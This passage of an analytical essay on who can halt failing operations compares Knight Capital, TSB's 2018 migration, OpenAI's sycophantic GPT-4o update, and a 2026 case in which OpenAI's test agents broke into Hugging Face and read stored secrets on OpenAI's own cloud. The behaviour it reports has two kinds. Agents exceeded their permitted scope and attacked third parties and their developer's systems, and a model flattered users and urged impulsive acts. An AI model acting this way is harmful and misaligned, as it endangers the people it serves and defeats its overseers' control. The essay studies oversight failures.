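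The SEC brought its case only against the company, Knight, which paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. More than four months before the failure, the certificate had given the chief executive a reason to ask who would disconnect a faulty program and when. But its wording did not require him to ask, and it is easy to sign a general statement that controls comply without knowing the answer. If he had had to certify that staff had rehearsed disconnecting each program, Knight would at least have had to hold the rehearsals.

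### The bank that had already postponed once

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. Customers immediately had trouble using its website, app, telephone service and branches. The problems affected 1.9 million people, and TSB took until December to resolve them all.

TSB had made it unusually clear who was answerable for the migration. Under his statement of responsibilities, Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing it. He also answered for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the contractor that was building the new system and would run it. SABIS and TSB were both owned by the Spanish bank Sabadell. TSB's risk register listed Abarca as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. The dates in the table come from the Prudential Regulation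 Authority's *Final Notice* (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2017 | TSB decides to postpone the migration planned for November; Abarca is instrumental in the decision |
| October 2017 | Abarca and other executives report faults in services that have already moved to the new system |
| 18 January 2018 | TSB's risk team warns that meeting an April date will mean departing from the testing plan |
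| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is comfortable about being ready, with some tests still to finish |
| 10 April | The board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option |
| 17 April | Abarca attests that SABIS is prepared; SABIS completes the remaining tests |
| 18 April | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending that TSB go ahead |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrates, and services fail |
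| 13 April 2023 | The PRA fines Abarca |

The board made the final decision through a committee, so Abarca could not have cancelled the migration by himself. But the directors relied on him to tell them whether SABIS was ready, and their papers never included SABIS's letter. He could probably have stopped the migration by refusing to sign his attestation. The attestation repeated SABIS's assurances in a single paragraph and added that he was satisfied they could be relied upon.

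The PRA found that he had failed to take these reasonable steps:

- He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job, even after the services that moved early had run into trouble.
- He did not obtain enough evidence that SABIS and its most important suppliers had finished preparing, or that SABIS was supervising those suppliers properly.
- He relied on SABIS's letter without investigating or challenging it enough. Parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen, and most of the suppliers' confirmations behind it listed unfinished tasks or tests.

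Abarca could have asked for an updated letter with almost no effort, but the answer might have forced a second public postponement. He had also run SABIS's Spanish business before joining TSB and had co-written a 2016 memo recommending the new system. The experiments on escalation of commitment suggest that someone in his position would find it hard to conclude that SABIS was not ready. But he had helped stop the same project seven months earlier, so he was plainly capable of it. The PRA also accepted that he and TSB had always intended to migrate only when they were ready.

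TSB could have delayed the migration, because its contract let it stay on the computer systems of Lloyds, its former owner, until 2024. It was practically impossible to return to those systems after the migration, so a halt was useful only beforehand. The bank had separate deadlines for giving up its fallback and for moving the data, and it reached the fallback deadline a week before SABIS had finished its tests.

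The PRA fined Abarca for not finding out enough to know whether he should halt the migration, rather than for failing to halt it. If warnings often fail to reach the accountable person, a law would have to punish something close to this. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The penalty was 15% of his yearly income of £777,357, less a 30% discount for settling. It came to £81,620, or about 38 days' income, and he paid it five years after the migration. He might have lost far more in reputation, but a fine of that size would hardly outweigh the embarrassment of postponing twice.

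### An update withdrawn in five days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to launch the update. Automated tests had gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it before launch. The company relied on the test results and user feedback over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

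OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday. It monitored the model's use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had withdrawn the update about five days after it began releasing it.

OpenAI said that "we" decided to launch the update and did not identify anyone by name or job title. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions from the public about what had gone wrong, but that does not establish that she approved the update or could have blocked it. OpenAI promised to block launches over problems that it could not measure precisely, even if users liked the model. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly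 before every launch, but did not say who would give the approval.

The testers had little to back them up. OpenAI's safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. A tester who disliked the model's tone had only an impression to set against favourable data, and no rule gave that impression any weight. The new rule gives it some weight, and would give it more if testers knew which person had to respond to their concerns.

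The people who approved the ChatGPT update considered a warning and rejected it, so this was a misjudgement more than a deferral. They might well pass a test of reasonable steps. They could reverse the update fairly easily after release because the old version still existed and customers could keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. TSB did not have that option once it had moved its data.

### Who could stop the tests at OpenAI

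In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had several chances to stop the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. One came on 27 June, when on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report. If they only advised, someone else presumably had the authority to decide. OpenAI has not identified that person or said whether the staff could have stopped the run themselves.

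Stopping that day would have caused little disruption, because it meant interrupting an internal test that no customer depended on. Waiting led to much more disruption. After the break-in, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, and in late August Axios reported that the company was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra.

The next chance to stop came on 5 July, after the agents had crashed the software store. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. Tests resumed on 7 July. The halt was fairly prompt, but the people in charge were solving a security problem in one piece of software. Without the warning from May, they had no reason to question whether the tests should continue.

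The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not know about it at the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another group to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, but the investigators could not establish why. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face itself ended the attack, two days after detecting it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI decided to stop it.

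| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, which has announced a break-in, whether the attackers reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Receives an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Blocks the test from running anywhere and connects its agents to the break-in |
| 23 July | Reports that it has shut down all work with the family of models mainly involved |
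| 25 July | Stops all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | Finds another version from the same family and shuts it down |

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. Responders needed some of that time to discover that a test was the cause. Meanwhile, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, which can include passwords and similar credentials. Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff would have had to pause the activity by about 12:35 unless they could show the alert was a false alarm. The agents read the secrets about two hours after that.

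It also seems that OpenAI could not halt everything at once, since ten days passed between the first attempt and the last shutdown. It is now building tools that would let responders find and stop tests across the whole company. It estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Almost everything known about who decided what comes from OpenAI. Wijk and his colleagues examined the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI's timeline is unusually detailed for a company, and parts of it are embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more believable. But outsiders still cannot check whether someone in May or June wanted to stop the tests and lost the argument. OpenAI's internal safety group and its board's Safety and Security Committee have both reviewed its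 planned fixes.

### Will, authority, information and speed

The five cases differ in what kept people from stopping sooner.

| Case | Who was named in advance | Who could have stopped it | What they knew | Cost of stopping | When the halt came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | The manager of each platform | The managers of Claymore and Tartan, on their own platforms | That Piper was on fire | Lost production | After about an hour at Claymore |
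| Knight Capital | The chief executive, for the controls | Staff on duty, though nobody had told them when | That trades were piling up, but not why | Some lost business | After about 45 minutes |
| TSB | The chief information officer | The board, or Abarca by refusing his attestation | That some preparations were incomplete | A second postponement | Never |
| GPT-4o | Nobody publicly | Unclear | Testers' doubts and good test results | A delayed update | About five days after release began |
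| OpenAI's tests | Nobody publicly | Unclear | Different teams knew different things | An interrupted internal test | 22 days after the June alert |

Claymore is the clearest failure of will. The manager had the power to stop production and knew that the platform at the other end of the pipeline was burning, but he waited. Even there, a fixed rule, such as shutting down whenever a linked platform sent a distress call, might have worked better than a larger penalty.

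A lack of will may also have played a part at OpenAI after the May warning, and at TSB, where Abarca had reasons not to look too hard at SABIS's letter. In both cases a lack of information explains at least as much. Abarca lacked good evidence of SABIS's readiness because he had not insisted on it, while OpenAI's leaders in July did not know there was an earlier warning to ask about. Personal liability could plausibly have made Abarca ask more questions, but he was already liable and did not ask them.

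Failures of authority are harder to see from outside, because reports often describe what staff did without explaining what they were allowed to do. Knight's technicians could evidently disconnect the program, since somebody eventually did, but they lacked a rule that made disconnecting it the normal response rather than a drastic one. The testers of GPT-4o could object to a launch but apparently could not block it. OpenAI has promised to settle who may pause its tests, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

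Speed mattered most at Knight and in the last hours at OpenAI. If a chief executive had learned of Knight's problem at 9:40 and ordered a halt after ten minutes on the telephone, that would have been faster than most executives act, but at its average rate of loss the company would have lost about $100 million during the call. No threat of punishment could make a person reliably fast enough. The executive could have helped earlier by making sure that the program would disconnect itself once an account passed its limit.

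Knight's chief executive signed more than four months before the failure, while Abarca signed his attestation only three days before TSB began its migration, when he knew exactly which decision depended on it. Neither signature helped, and both men had relied on assurances from people below them or outside the company. A signature is worth little, however close to the event it comes, if the person signing has not tested those assurances.

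### The halts that nobody investigates

All five cases are at least partly failures, because people investigate failures. If Claymore's manager had stopped the oil at 22:05, he would appear in the inquiry's report as a minor figure who did his job. If TSB had postponed its migration again and then completed it smoothly, the PRA would have had no reason to publish a notice about Abarca.

His first postponement shows how easily a successful halt can go unrecorded. In September 2017 he helped stop the project because it was not ready, which is what the SM&CR is meant to encourage named senior managers to do. The public can read about his part only because the project later failed, and the PRA described it in a single sentence.

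Counting disasters in which a named executive failed to stop cannot show whether accountable-executive regimes work. Suppose that executives at 100 companies receive a serious warning, and that half of the warnings would lead to disaster if ignored. Where nobody is named, 60 executives halt and 40 carry on, causing 20 disasters. Where the law names someone, 90 halt and 10 carry on, causing five. Naming people has prevented three-quarters of the disasters. But the official reports on the remaining five would each describe a named person who failed to stop, and someone who read only those reports might conclude that naming people was useless.

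Case reports can also make stopping look wiser than it is, because needless halts seldom lead to an inquiry either. An executive who shut down a useful AI system for a month over a false alarm may have done a little harm to each of thousands of customers, but no judge will hold a two-year inquiry into it.

Developers could correct some of this by keeping better records. The Decoder reported that METR, which had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. A log of incidents would omit any halt that prevented one, so companies would also need to record each time someone paused a model or a test, who ordered the pause, how long after the first warning it came, and whether the alarm proved false. They should also record when someone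 asked for a halt and did not get one, since an executive would be most tempted to forget those decisions.
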